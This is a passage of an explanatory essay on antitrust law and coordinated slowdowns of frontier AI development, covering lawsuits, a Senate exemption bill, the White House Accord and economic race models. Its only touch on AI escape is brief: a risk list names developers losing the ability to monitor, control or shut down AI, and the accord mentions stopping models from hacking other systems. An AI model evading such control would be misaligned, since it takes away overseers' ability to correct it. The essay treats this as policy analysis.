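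He overstates the exemption. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million, but any company that trains a model above a set amount of compute must still publish some information about it and report serious incidents. His general point still holds, and it answers Miller's example of a ten-person start-up, which is not going to train a frontier model. It is a weaker answer for a company about to reach the frontier, the challenger that the leading companies have most reason to fear. That company would become subject to the full set of rules just as it became able to take their customers. If governments also capped the number of licences, which Amodei has not proposed, being exempt below the frontier would not help it at all.

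In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he says but distrusts the plan. He argues that all the proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. He especially doubts the proposal to give evaluators desks inside the companies. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them, under threat of heavy fines. Someone also has to pay the AI evaluators. If the developers pay them well, they will depend on the companies they inspect, but if they earn a fifth of what the employees beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf expects something like the relationship between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accountants who approved its books before it collapsed.

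This is a better objection than the charge of bad faith because it holds even if everyone involved is sincere. But it is not an argument for more competition. Karpf thinks the present race for market share is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes", and he wants the government to enforce the rules. Amodei's November principles partly provide for this, since the government or licensed testers could block a model under them.

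### The subscribers' lawsuit

The claim that a slowdown would cheat customers is now before a federal court in California. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They want to represent everyone in the United States who pays for one of the four services.

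They say the companies made an illegal agreement that began with July's "Pacing the Frontier" statement and was mostly made on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed the essay on the day it came out. They argue that the agreement lowers quality for subscribers, who pay for a service that keeps improving and get less for their money if the companies agree to improve it more slowly than competition would force them to.

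The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which the companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, the Associated Press reports, or to companies asking the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. His warning is hard to reconcile with the claim for damages, since people who fear that AI will kill them should not mind much if it improves slowly.

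The plaintiffs will probably struggle to prove an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), American courts have required plaintiffs in such cases to offer facts that point to an agreement, beyond the fact that companies acted alike. Musk, Altman and Hassabis praised an essay but committed their companies to nothing specific. The July statement asked the government for help, and the law generally protects companies that jointly petition the government. The plaintiffs would also have to show that customers lost something. Anthropic later postponed a training run, but that would help the plaintiffs only if the company had relied on its rivals to wait too.

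The case appears to be at an early stage. The companies had not commented when the Associated Press reported on it the day after the filing, and no ruling had been reported by early December. Even a weak lawsuit may lead company lawyers to advise against the next joint statement. That would be good if it discouraged the companies from agreeing on prices or on a ceiling for testing, but it could just as easily discourage them from agreeing to wait.

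### Safety as a defence in court

If a court found an agreement, the companies would want to argue that it made the public safer. The Supreme Court rejected such a defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to bid too low and then do shoddy work, making bridges and buildings dangerous.

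The Court did not decide whether this was true. It held that a company accused of restraining trade may argue that its agreement helps competition, but not that competition is bad for the public. Justice John Paul Stevens called the society's defence a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy.

The engineers' case applies almost exactly to licensees who fix prices so that they can all afford safety research. They would be making the engineers' argument about a different product, and they would very likely lose. The case applies less exactly to a pacing agreement, which does not fix prices. Still, developers who defended such an agreement by saying that rivalry makes them reckless would also be arguing that competition is the problem. An unnamed antitrust specialist quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says the case arguably prevents officials from weighing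 safety benefits against harm to competition at all. The specialist adds that if safety could excuse a restraint, companies would soon find other worthy aims to excuse theirs.

Another contributor thinks ordinary antitrust analysis can already handle legitimate cooperation, but warns of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Most of the specialists whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed a formal exemption, though many would welcome guidance from the agencies on what companies may do together. One opponent, whose reasoning was closer to Karpf's, argued that the large developers have already shown they lack the incentive to protect the public, so the government should regulate them in advance.

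*Professional Engineers* is weak evidence about safety. The Court did not consider whether lower fees lead to worse engineering, and it accepted that competition might occasionally have bad results. It ruled on who can grant an exemption from antitrust law, and said that an industry that believes competition is dangerous should ask Congress for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said at a hearing in September that "there is no world" in which he would agree to such an exemption for "the most powerful companies in the history of the world".

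## The case for a supervised agreement on pace and safety but not on price

People who believe that developers would lose too much by slowing down alone, but would also abuse a general permission to collude, tend to want a limited permission. Developers could agree on how fast to develop AI and how thoroughly to test it, and a public authority would supervise their agreements. They would still compete on price and service.

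Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an article supporting a bill in the US Congress, gives an example. Under June's executive order, companies can let the government examine a new model for up to 30 days before release. Suppose several would rather allow 90. A company that did this alone might release its model two months after its rivals. If they all did it, none would fall behind the others, and customers could still choose the cheapest service. But the companies would have agreed on when to sell their products, and American courts are very suspicious of such agreements.

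### Why a pause is the hardest case

AI companies can cooperate on safety by testing one another's models, reporting accidents, sharing research methods, pooling computing power or writing common standards. A coordinated pause is legally riskier than any of these because the companies agree to stop developing and releasing products, which a court may see as a plain restriction of output.

Felstead also points out that a pause nobody can check achieves little. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with technological catastrophe, published a letter asking all labs to stop their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. To work, a pause needs firm commitments, a duty to notify the other companies, a way to verify that they have stopped, and consequences for breaking the deal. Each of these is also evidence of an agreement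 between competitors, so adding them makes a pause easier to prosecute as well as more likely to work.

OpenAI's charter could raise this problem. It promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that OpenAI could legally decide on its own to stop competing, but would presumably need the other project's consent to assist it. The two would then have an agreement under which one of them stops producing, and cartel law could apply.

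A company that lost such a case could owe three times the harm it caused. It could also face lawsuits from customers and from state attorneys general, who need not follow the federal government's lead. Subscribers have already sued over much less than a signed agreement to pause. Felstead worries most that company lawyers will forbid even cooperation that a court would probably allow.

There is some evidence that this happens. Chinese developers have copied abilities from American models by distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. American companies have a strong commercial interest in stopping them. Yet Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. He estimated that distillation had helped shrink the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

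Meserole represents companies that would benefit from a looser law, but his example is good because it is hard to see why else they would avoid the subject. The example doesn't show that the same companies would agree to slow down if the law allowed it, since fighting distillation protects their profits and a pause would reduce their sales. The Just Security article accepts that competitive pressure and personal rivalries also limit cooperation.

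### What existing law could allow

New guidance from the two antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, would be the quickest way to reassure the lawyers. In 2000 the agencies issued joint guidelines on how competitors could work together, including "safety zones" for cooperation unlikely to do harm. They withdrew the guidelines as outdated in December 2024 and did not replace them. Ferguson, who now chairs the Commission and is suspicious of the AI companies' requests, voted against the withdrawal.

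In February 2026 the agencies asked the public whether they should write new guidelines. Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center, a former general counsel of the Commission, called the inquiry timely, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked specifically for guidance on AI safety and security. In such guidance, the agencies could say that they would weigh the benefits of a pause that followed a failed safety test, instead of treating the pause as automatically illegal. But the guidance would not bind private plaintiffs or the states, so subscribers could still sue.

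Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review, which gives its view of how antitrust law applies to a specific plan. The Federal Trade Commission gives similar advisory opinions. Just Security's writers object that these answers often take months, which is too slow when researchers have just found a dangerous flaw. The delay matters less for a standing arrangement, because companies could submit a plan for pausing well before they needed it. The plan would include the test that triggers a pause and the conditions for ending it. If a model later failed the test, the companies could pause that day.

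The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives firmer protection to joint research. If someone sues over a qualifying project, the court must weigh its benefits, and companies that lose pay only for the actual harm, not three times as much. The act could cover joint safety experiments and exchanges of research results. Companies must notify the government of their venture to get the full protection, so the act suits formal projects better than quick, informal exchanges between researchers.

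The act also excludes agreements that restrict output, so it does not protect a pause. Felstead suggests that Congress amend it to permit restrictions demonstrably linked to reducing risk. The process would have to be transparent, limited in time and open to review. It could apply only to specific events, such as the discovery of a dangerous new capability.

Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust exemption suggests. He is probably right about testing and standards. One specialist the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted also thought that a standards body could do useful work under current law. A binding pause, which advocates of pacing want most, is much harder to fit into these routes.

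### The Senate bill

Congress has solved a similar problem. In 2014, companies were reluctant to warn competitors about cyberattacks because their lawyers saw an antitrust risk. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that antitrust law should not prevent such warnings, but companies remained uncertain. Twenty months later, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted the warnings from antitrust law.

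The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would do something similar for AI. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and a member of each party sponsored it in the House. Companies could share information, help one another, or agree to delay or limit AI systems, but only to reduce one of six risks:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, copies or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
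- AI substantially helps someone build or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health.
- Developers or authorities largely lose the ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI system.
- AI improves itself, or greatly helps to, in a way that makes any of these outcomes substantially more likely.
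- Outsiders gain unauthorised access to AI, either on behalf of one of those four countries or in a way that creates one of the other risks.

This list would cover much of what Amodei wants, since his waiting period is aimed at the risk from self-improvement. The list would not cover a slowdown to protect jobs or to give the public longer to get used to AI.

Before delaying anything together, companies would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing, naming the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not have to wait for approval. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and solely to reduce the risk, with no more than "an insubstantial part" of the action serving any other purpose. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove this, or if the delay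 was likely to increase the risks overall. That last condition might apply to a group of American companies whose pause let a less careful Chinese developer take the lead.

The supervision is weaker than it first appears. The notices would be secret, so customers, newcomers and the press could not find out what the companies had agreed. The bill sets no date by which a delay must end or come up for renewal. Felstead proposed three conditions for a change to the research act, and the bill clearly meets only one, the possibility of review. The bill's protection would depend heavily on how carefully the Justice Department read the notices. One of the Chamber's specialists, who preferred a business review to an exemption, wished for "more confidence that today's antitrust agencies would perform better".

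The bill also leaves a gap in its treatment of ordinary collusion. Its protection for sharing information expressly excludes fixing prices, dividing markets, organising boycotts and exchanging price information, but its protection for agreements to delay or limit AI has no such exclusion. An agreement on subscription prices would still be illegal, because it neither delays nor limits an AI system. It is less certain that dividing customers would be illegal, because companies might agree that each would offer a powerful model only to certain customers and describe this as a limit on its "deployment" or "use". They might also agree to refuse a start-up access to their models on the ground that it could copy them.

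The companies would then have to convince a court that security was their only real purpose, and many such schemes would probably fail. The Just Security article concludes that the safeguards make abuse "highly unlikely". That seems right about price fixing but too confident about dividing up customers or shutting out newcomers. Its writers belong to the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors and supports the bill. Congress could remove most of the doubt by applying the ban on price fixing, market division and boycotts to both kinds of cooperation.

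The exclusive-purpose requirement creates the opposite problem for honest companies. A company that postpones a training run also saves money and has more time to sell its current model. A plaintiff could argue that these benefits were a substantial reason for the delay. Cautious lawyers might therefore advise against a pause even with the exemption in force.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had tried to attach an exemption to defence legislation, but Hawley's refusal in September shows how hostile some of their colleagues are. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout attacks the companies' whole programme of immunity from the laws against collusion, a regulator that deals only with AI, and a ban on state AI laws. She thinks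 each of these would free them from ordinary law. Her objection is weaker against a narrow exemption on its own, which would leave the states free to regulate AI, than against all three measures together.

Several of the Chamber's specialists had a more practical objection, fearing that Congress would write a clumsy rule or one that technology soon made obsolete. Agencies can change guidance more easily than Congress can change a law. But guidance that is easy to withdraw gives companies less assurance, as they learned in 2024.

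### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies and the US government signed a joint safety document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred name for AI. The signatories were Trump, Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Each company promises to set up controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. It gives its oversight staff enough power to keep the models from hacking other systems. An independent external auditor assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee reviews the internal and external reports.

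Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump spoke of appointing about ten people to oversee it, and the text leaves open the possibility that the four steps will become law. Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

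None of the steps limits how fast a company may develop AI. Trump said the same day that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI was pacing its progress, sometimes by not training a model, but he was describing his own company's decisions.

The accord is some evidence that rivals can agree on common safety terms under government oversight without discussing prices. It is weak evidence for a supervised pacing agreement, because no signatory has to hold back a product while another catches up. Signatories therefore have little temptation to cheat, and little in the accord looks like a restriction of output. The accord also has no penalties, so it does not show how well the government would supervise an agreement that cost the companies money.

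### Whether talks about pace can stay separate from price

Opponents can argue that an agreement on pace is already an agreement about what customers get for their money. Suppose one licensee charges $20 a month for its best model, and a rival plans to release a better one at the same price in March. The first company would have to cut its price or lose subscribers. If the two agree to wait until September, the first company can keep charging $20 for another six months, though neither has mentioned prices. If its sales staff knew that no better model was coming before September, they could also offer business customers smaller discounts in spring.

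Supporters can reply that any rule requiring more testing delays products, and that people accept this for medicines and aircraft. Even if a pause would affect prices, supporters only have to show that companies could agree to it without also agreeing on prices. During the pause, each company could still undercut the others on its existing models or offer faster and more reliable service. How hard they would compete depends on the economics of agreements that cover only part of a business.

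Good design would make it easier to keep pricing out of the agreement. If the companies dealt only with a shared outside auditor, as in one version of the scheme by Alaga and Schuett, their executives would not need to meet. Sales staff would find a pause harder to plan around if it ended when a model passed a test rather than on a preset date. A government official could attend any remaining discussions, and the companies could exclude staff who set prices.

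These measures would keep discussions of pace and safety separate from discussions of price, but the agreement would still affect competition. As Felstead points out about the auditor, one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. That would harm customers, and somebody has to decide whether the extra safety justifies the harm. American courts have said that they will not make that judgement, so supporters of a binding pause need Congress to make it or to authorize an agency to make it.

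### Whether a government rule would be better

If Congress has to act anyway, it could order the developers to slow down. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring them to stop when a model crosses a set capability threshold. Such a law would largely remove the antitrust problem. It would also bind a developer that refused to join a voluntary agreement, which is probably the one that most needs restraining.

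The best argument for letting companies agree anyway is that a law may come too late. When Felstead recommended a law in June, he saw no sign that one was imminent. In cybersecurity, Congress passed a law 20 months after the agencies' statement. Felstead cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, that the length of software tasks AI can complete by itself doubles about every four months. At that rate, the length would grow 32-fold in 20 months. A law would also have to name in advance the capabilities that trigger a pause. Developers will probably be the first to see a danger the law doesn't list, and they would need to warn one another before Congress could respond.

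But an agreement could also delay legislation. If the companies appear to have the problem under control, politicians have less reason to regulate them. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", whereas Sacks, who was by then advising Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

It would therefore make sense to treat a company agreement as temporary. Hanley and Rao reject the antitrust exemption as a ruse and instead propose a structure for safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". A binding pause probably needs protection from lawsuits, but Congress could make that protection temporary too, by having the exemption expire after a year or two, or as soon as a law on pacing took effect. The Senate bill contains no expiry date.

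## How much of the race comes from rivalry

Supporters and critics of a slowdown disagree about how much AI developers would slow down without rivals. A company with no rivals would still want the revenue from a better model, and its managers might still underestimate the danger. Every frontier developer has rivals, so nobody can observe what one would do without them. Most of the evidence comes from mathematical models, in which economists can remove the rivals and see what changes.

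### The first race model

The formal argument goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

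If no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself, the risk of disaster depends on three things: the number of teams, *n*, the importance of skill, *µ*, and enmity, *e*. When *µ* is high, a team gains little by cutting corners on safety. Enmity is how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. In equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own safety level, the probability of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. With *µ* and *e* both at 1, the probability is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If enmity falls to 0.5, it drops to zero for two teams and 60% for five.

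In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, the only drawback of precautions is that they make a team less likely to beat its rivals. A single team would therefore take every precaution, so all the danger in the model comes from rivalry. This result depends on the model's assumptions, because a real monopolist would have to pay for its safety work and wait longer for its revenue.

Even here, having fewer rivals does not always reduce the risk. If each team knows its own skill but not the others', only the less skilled teams take risks, and a less skilled team is less likely to win when there are many teams. With *µ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the formulas give a 3% chance of disaster for two teams and 1.3% for five. Information can also increase the risk. In the two-team race with *µ* and *e* at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% once the teams know their own skill. This is a reason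 to be cautious about showing licensees one another's progress while they are still racing.

### Whether each extra developer adds danger

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises its chance of being first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the company down. As more companies enter, each spends a larger share of its budget on speed. If the industry's total resources are fixed, splitting them among more companies therefore shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

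Companies race when there are more than a critical number of them, even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a company that drops out would suffer the same catastrophe as one that stays in, so it may as well "participate and hope to be the one that wins". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar "suicide region" from the theory of when to make an uncertain investment. In its model, a greater risk of catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which racers release the technology despite its negative expected value, rather than deterring them.

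If the AI industry is in this position, executives who warn of catastrophe while building the technology may be sincere. They could all prefer a slower race and still have no reason to leave the current one.

In the model, giving every company more resources, as protected profits might, always brings AGI closer. It also makes AGI safer when there are fewer companies than the critical number, because they can fund more safety work alongside their research, but more dangerous when there are more. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This resembles the case for a few licensees with secure profits, but nobody knows whether today's handful of frontier developers is above or below the critical number. The policy also relies on having fewer companies, and collusion among licensees doesn't reduce their number.

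An earlier paper by Polborn alone, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), reached a different result about the number of developers. In its model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its AI. A less restricted AI is stronger against competitors, but if any developer's AI passes an unknown danger point, everyone suffers a catastrophe. A lone developer would be fairly careful. Two rivals are the most reckless, and each further rival makes them all a little less so. The gain from loosening the restrictions slightly is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of developers. This equals 0.25 for two developers, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. The gain falls because a slightly stronger AI seldom changes who wins in a crowded field.

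This holds only when winning is worth less to a developer than avoiding the catastrophe. If winning is worth more, three rivals are more reckless than two in Polborn's formula. In both models, danger rises when a second developer appears, but the models differ on the effect of adding more, so cutting five competitors to three might help or do harm.

Polborn's other main result, which depends less on such details, is that every developer ends up as reckless as the most reckless one, even if the others care much more about safety. The least restricted AI determines the danger for everybody, so a company that restricts its own AI more reduces its chance of winning without making anyone safer. An agreement that left out the most reckless developer could therefore achieve very little.

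### What a month of delay has to be worth

Unlike these models, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a length of time. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three developers during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research, chooses how much to use for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe caused by any developer ruins all three. If they survive, each has a business of some value, and one also wins a prize, commercial leadership. The earlier a developer finishes the takeoff, the more likely it is to win the prize.

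Slowing down lets safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability, which makes every later model less dangerous. But it also exposes the world to existing models for longer. Gan calls the net reduction in danger from waiting one more month the value of a month. If that value is 1%, waiting a month lowers the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, by 0.01.

Developers wait as long as the value of another month clears a certain hurdle, and rivalry raises that hurdle:

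1. Under a common rule, all three wait together, so nobody's chance of the prize changes. They lose only by receiving their money a month later. Gan sets this cost, *r*, at 0.25% a month, or 3% a year. They accept any delay worth at least that much.
2. A developer that waits alone pays the same 0.25% and also loses some of its chance of the prize. This second loss is κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Here κ is the advantage of a head start, set at 0.075, so that a year's lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The prize makes up a share π of the industry's final value, set at 0.5. With *N* = 3, the loss is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 ÷ 3, or 2.5%, which brings the cost of waiting to 2.75%.
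3. The lone developer makes only its own AI less dangerous, so it gets a third of the safety benefit that all three would have produced together. To justify a cost of 2.75%, a month must therefore be worth three times as much, about 8.3%.

In general, the hurdle is *r* under a common rule and *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π for a racing developer. With these inputs, the racing developer's hurdle is 8.3%, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of that 8.3%.

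| Who sets the pace | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing developers | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers whose speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
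| A common rule with no deadline | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Cutting research from 50% to 0.06% of compute makes the takeoff only about four times as long. Compute doubles every six months, so a slower developer has far more chips by the time it reaches each stage.

The common rule in the table maximises the developers' combined profit, without counting customers or anyone else who would suffer in a catastrophe. A perfectly disciplined cartel would therefore choose it out of self-interest, and in this scenario the companies would slow down enormously. They would reduce the risk much less if they had to hurry for another reason, such as staying ahead of China. If the common rule could add only 12 months, the upper end of Amodei's estimate of the American lead, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

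In the model, a developer that slows down alone also reduces the risk, but by much less than the common rule would. If one developer adopts the common rule's pace by itself, its two rivals cut their research from 50% of compute to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the improvement that the common rule would bring. UChicago Harris also reports that rivals should respond to a credible commitment by slowing down. In Gan's model, though, they may speed up instead if the prize is small.

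### How far the numbers can be trusted

The 18-month takeoff, the 75% risk and the three companies all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates of what will happen. Gan treats 75% as the upper end of a range.

No one has measured how much a head start is worth, either. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, then chose the value of κ that would make them do so. The 8.3% hurdle therefore reflects how strongly the prize would have to attract developers who know the danger is this great and still race this fast. But developers might be going fast because they think the danger is much smaller, in which case removing their rivals would change their behaviour less.

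In a second version of the scenario, the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. A racing developer's hurdle is then 1.7% a month, about seven times the common rule's. The rule would cut the probability to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of the first version's 69. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have median estimates of only 5% to 10%, but they don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so the model should use a higher figure. If the probability is below about 12%, impatience for profit and each developer's habit of counting only its share of the danger would be enough to explain the assumed pace without the contest.

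The share of the risk that comes from the prize itself is also hard to determine, because it depends on which cause is removed first. If Gan removes the contest first, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between the starting risk and the common rule's result. If each developer first has to count all the danger that its own research creates, the probability falls to 33% while the contest continues, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap, or 44% in the scenario with a 25% risk. So licensees that stopped competing for customers but ignored the danger they posed to one another would solve only part of the problem. Liability for harm, which makes a developer count more of the danger, could solve part of it even while competition continued.

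Delay helps only if safety research makes progress. If researchers learned nothing during the extra months, delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous models, and developers would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. Gan assumes that a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger of every later model by about 64%. People who doubt that safety research is this effective have reason to reject the result even if they accept its account of rivalry.

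Shortening the takeoff changes the results less. Gan cites published forecasts with medians of 9 to 18 months, so the scenario is at the slow end. If the takeoff lasts 9 months and the reward for a head start stays the same, developers put 95% of their compute into research and run a 77% risk. A common rule would lower that risk to about 10%.

### Slowing the race without collusion

Some of the same model's results weaken the case for having licensees collude. In the main version, Gan assumes that the industry's total danger at a given pace is the same however many developers there are, so when there are more developers, each counts a smaller share of the danger and races harder. Gan also tries assuming that each developer adds its own fixed amount of danger. The formula then gives a hurdle of about 7.5% for two developers, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five, so additional rivals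 hardly change how hard each one races. Total risk still rises with the number of developers in the cases Gan calculates, because there are more dangerous projects. Unlike a merger, a cartel would not reduce the number of projects.

Publishing everything would slow the race as much as a common rule. If each developer released all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so hurrying would not help anyone win the prize. Each developer would also be advancing everyone's AI, and would have to weigh all the added danger. The hurdle would fall from 8.3% to 0.25% without any agreement on pace. In practice, companies publish late and leave out what they prefer to keep secret, and both the delays and the omissions restore some of the rivalry. Full publication would also give the findings to foreign rivals, who are not in Gan's model, so it is a poor plan for a country worried about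 China. But its effect in the model shows that the race depends on secrecy as well as on the number of competitors, and companies that collude to protect their profits would have good reason to stay secretive.

A regulator could instead require more safety effort without limiting the pace. Requiring every developer to spend 25% of its compute on safety research instead of 5% would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, about the same reduction as going from three racing developers to two. The reduction would be larger if developers kept to their original pace, but safer development makes speed less risky, so they raise capability research from 50% of compute to 75%, leaving none for customers. They also speed up if safety research becomes a quarter more productive. The risk then falls to 66%, instead of the 63% it would reach at an unchanged pace. Combining the 25% safety requirement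 with a common rule on pace would bring the risk down to about 4%.

Gan applies this to the White House Accord, which leaves each company free to choose its own speed. Every signatory still gains as much as before by going faster, so in the model the accord does not slow the race. Turning its four steps into law would make them binding but would not change that incentive. The audits could still reduce the danger by increasing safety effort, though the model cannot show how well they would work.

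None of these calculations include prices or the revenue that companies earn during the takeoff. Gan's results support a limit on pace that binds every developer, but they don't support an agreement on prices.

### What companies would do if they could see each other stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin*, which studies why two companies that both want to stop might fail to.

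In the model, two companies advance their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The further the leading technology advances, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built. Each company's profits rise with the quality of its own technology and fall with the quality of its rival's.

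If each company can see immediately when the other stops, the technology always goes at least as far as a monopolist would take it. It goes no further than the point at which a company would stop even if it believed that its rival had already frozen its technology and that it could take the lead by continuing. At that point a company can safely stop first, because its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. Fudenberg and Koh find that these two limits are close together in several versions of the model.

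This gives rivalry a much smaller role than Gan's scenario does. A monopolist also keeps going until the danger outweighs the extra profit, so removing the competitor would not change much. The worst outcomes appear when the companies can't reliably tell what each other is doing. If each would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, both may keep going because neither expects a timely response, and the race can continue until disaster is certain. The same can happen if each suspects that its rival is irrational and will never stop. Better monitoring could prevent some of these outcomes while the companies continued to compete on price, service and safety.

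Armstrong and colleagues found that information made a race more dangerous. In their older model, each team chooses its safety level only once, so a team that sees a close rival can only cut corners. This is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's result because the companies in their model can respond to each other's restraint.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can each release their AI now, or test it and perhaps release it later. It compares what they do when they compete with what they do when they maximise their joint profit, as they would if they colluded. Releasing early wins a larger share of the market, but if the AI proves unsafe, the company pays for part of the harm and withdraws it. Competition can push both companies to release too soon, even when they would earn more together by waiting.

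Competition can also make companies release too late. If the two systems have similar faults and tests reveal little, each company would like the other to go first and discover the problems. Colluding companies would then release sooner than competing ones. If the AI is very likely to be unsafe, no company releases it early, with or without collusion. In the "suicide region", by contrast, greater danger widens the gap between competition and collusion. The results differ because a company in Choi and colleagues' model can avoid paying for harm by keeping its product off the market, which would not protect it from a shared catastrophe.

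Where collusion does stop companies from rushing, they release their AI at the time that is best for them. That time is also best for the public only if liability is set correctly. The harm that others bear, divided by the harm the company pays for, must equal the benefit to customers divided by the company's profit. For example, if customers gain twice as much from a safe AI as the company earns, the company should pay for a third of any harm. If it pays for less, two colluding companies could still release their AI too early.

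### People and language models in the same race

Experiments can show whether people behave as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them, and had each person run an imaginary company. They analysed the choices of 338 people from 172 pairs. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency.

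Unsafe choices also raised the risk that the winner would lose everything earned in the game. A player who always chose Unsafe ran the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that those who disliked risk would choose Unsafe less often. The data supported neither prediction.

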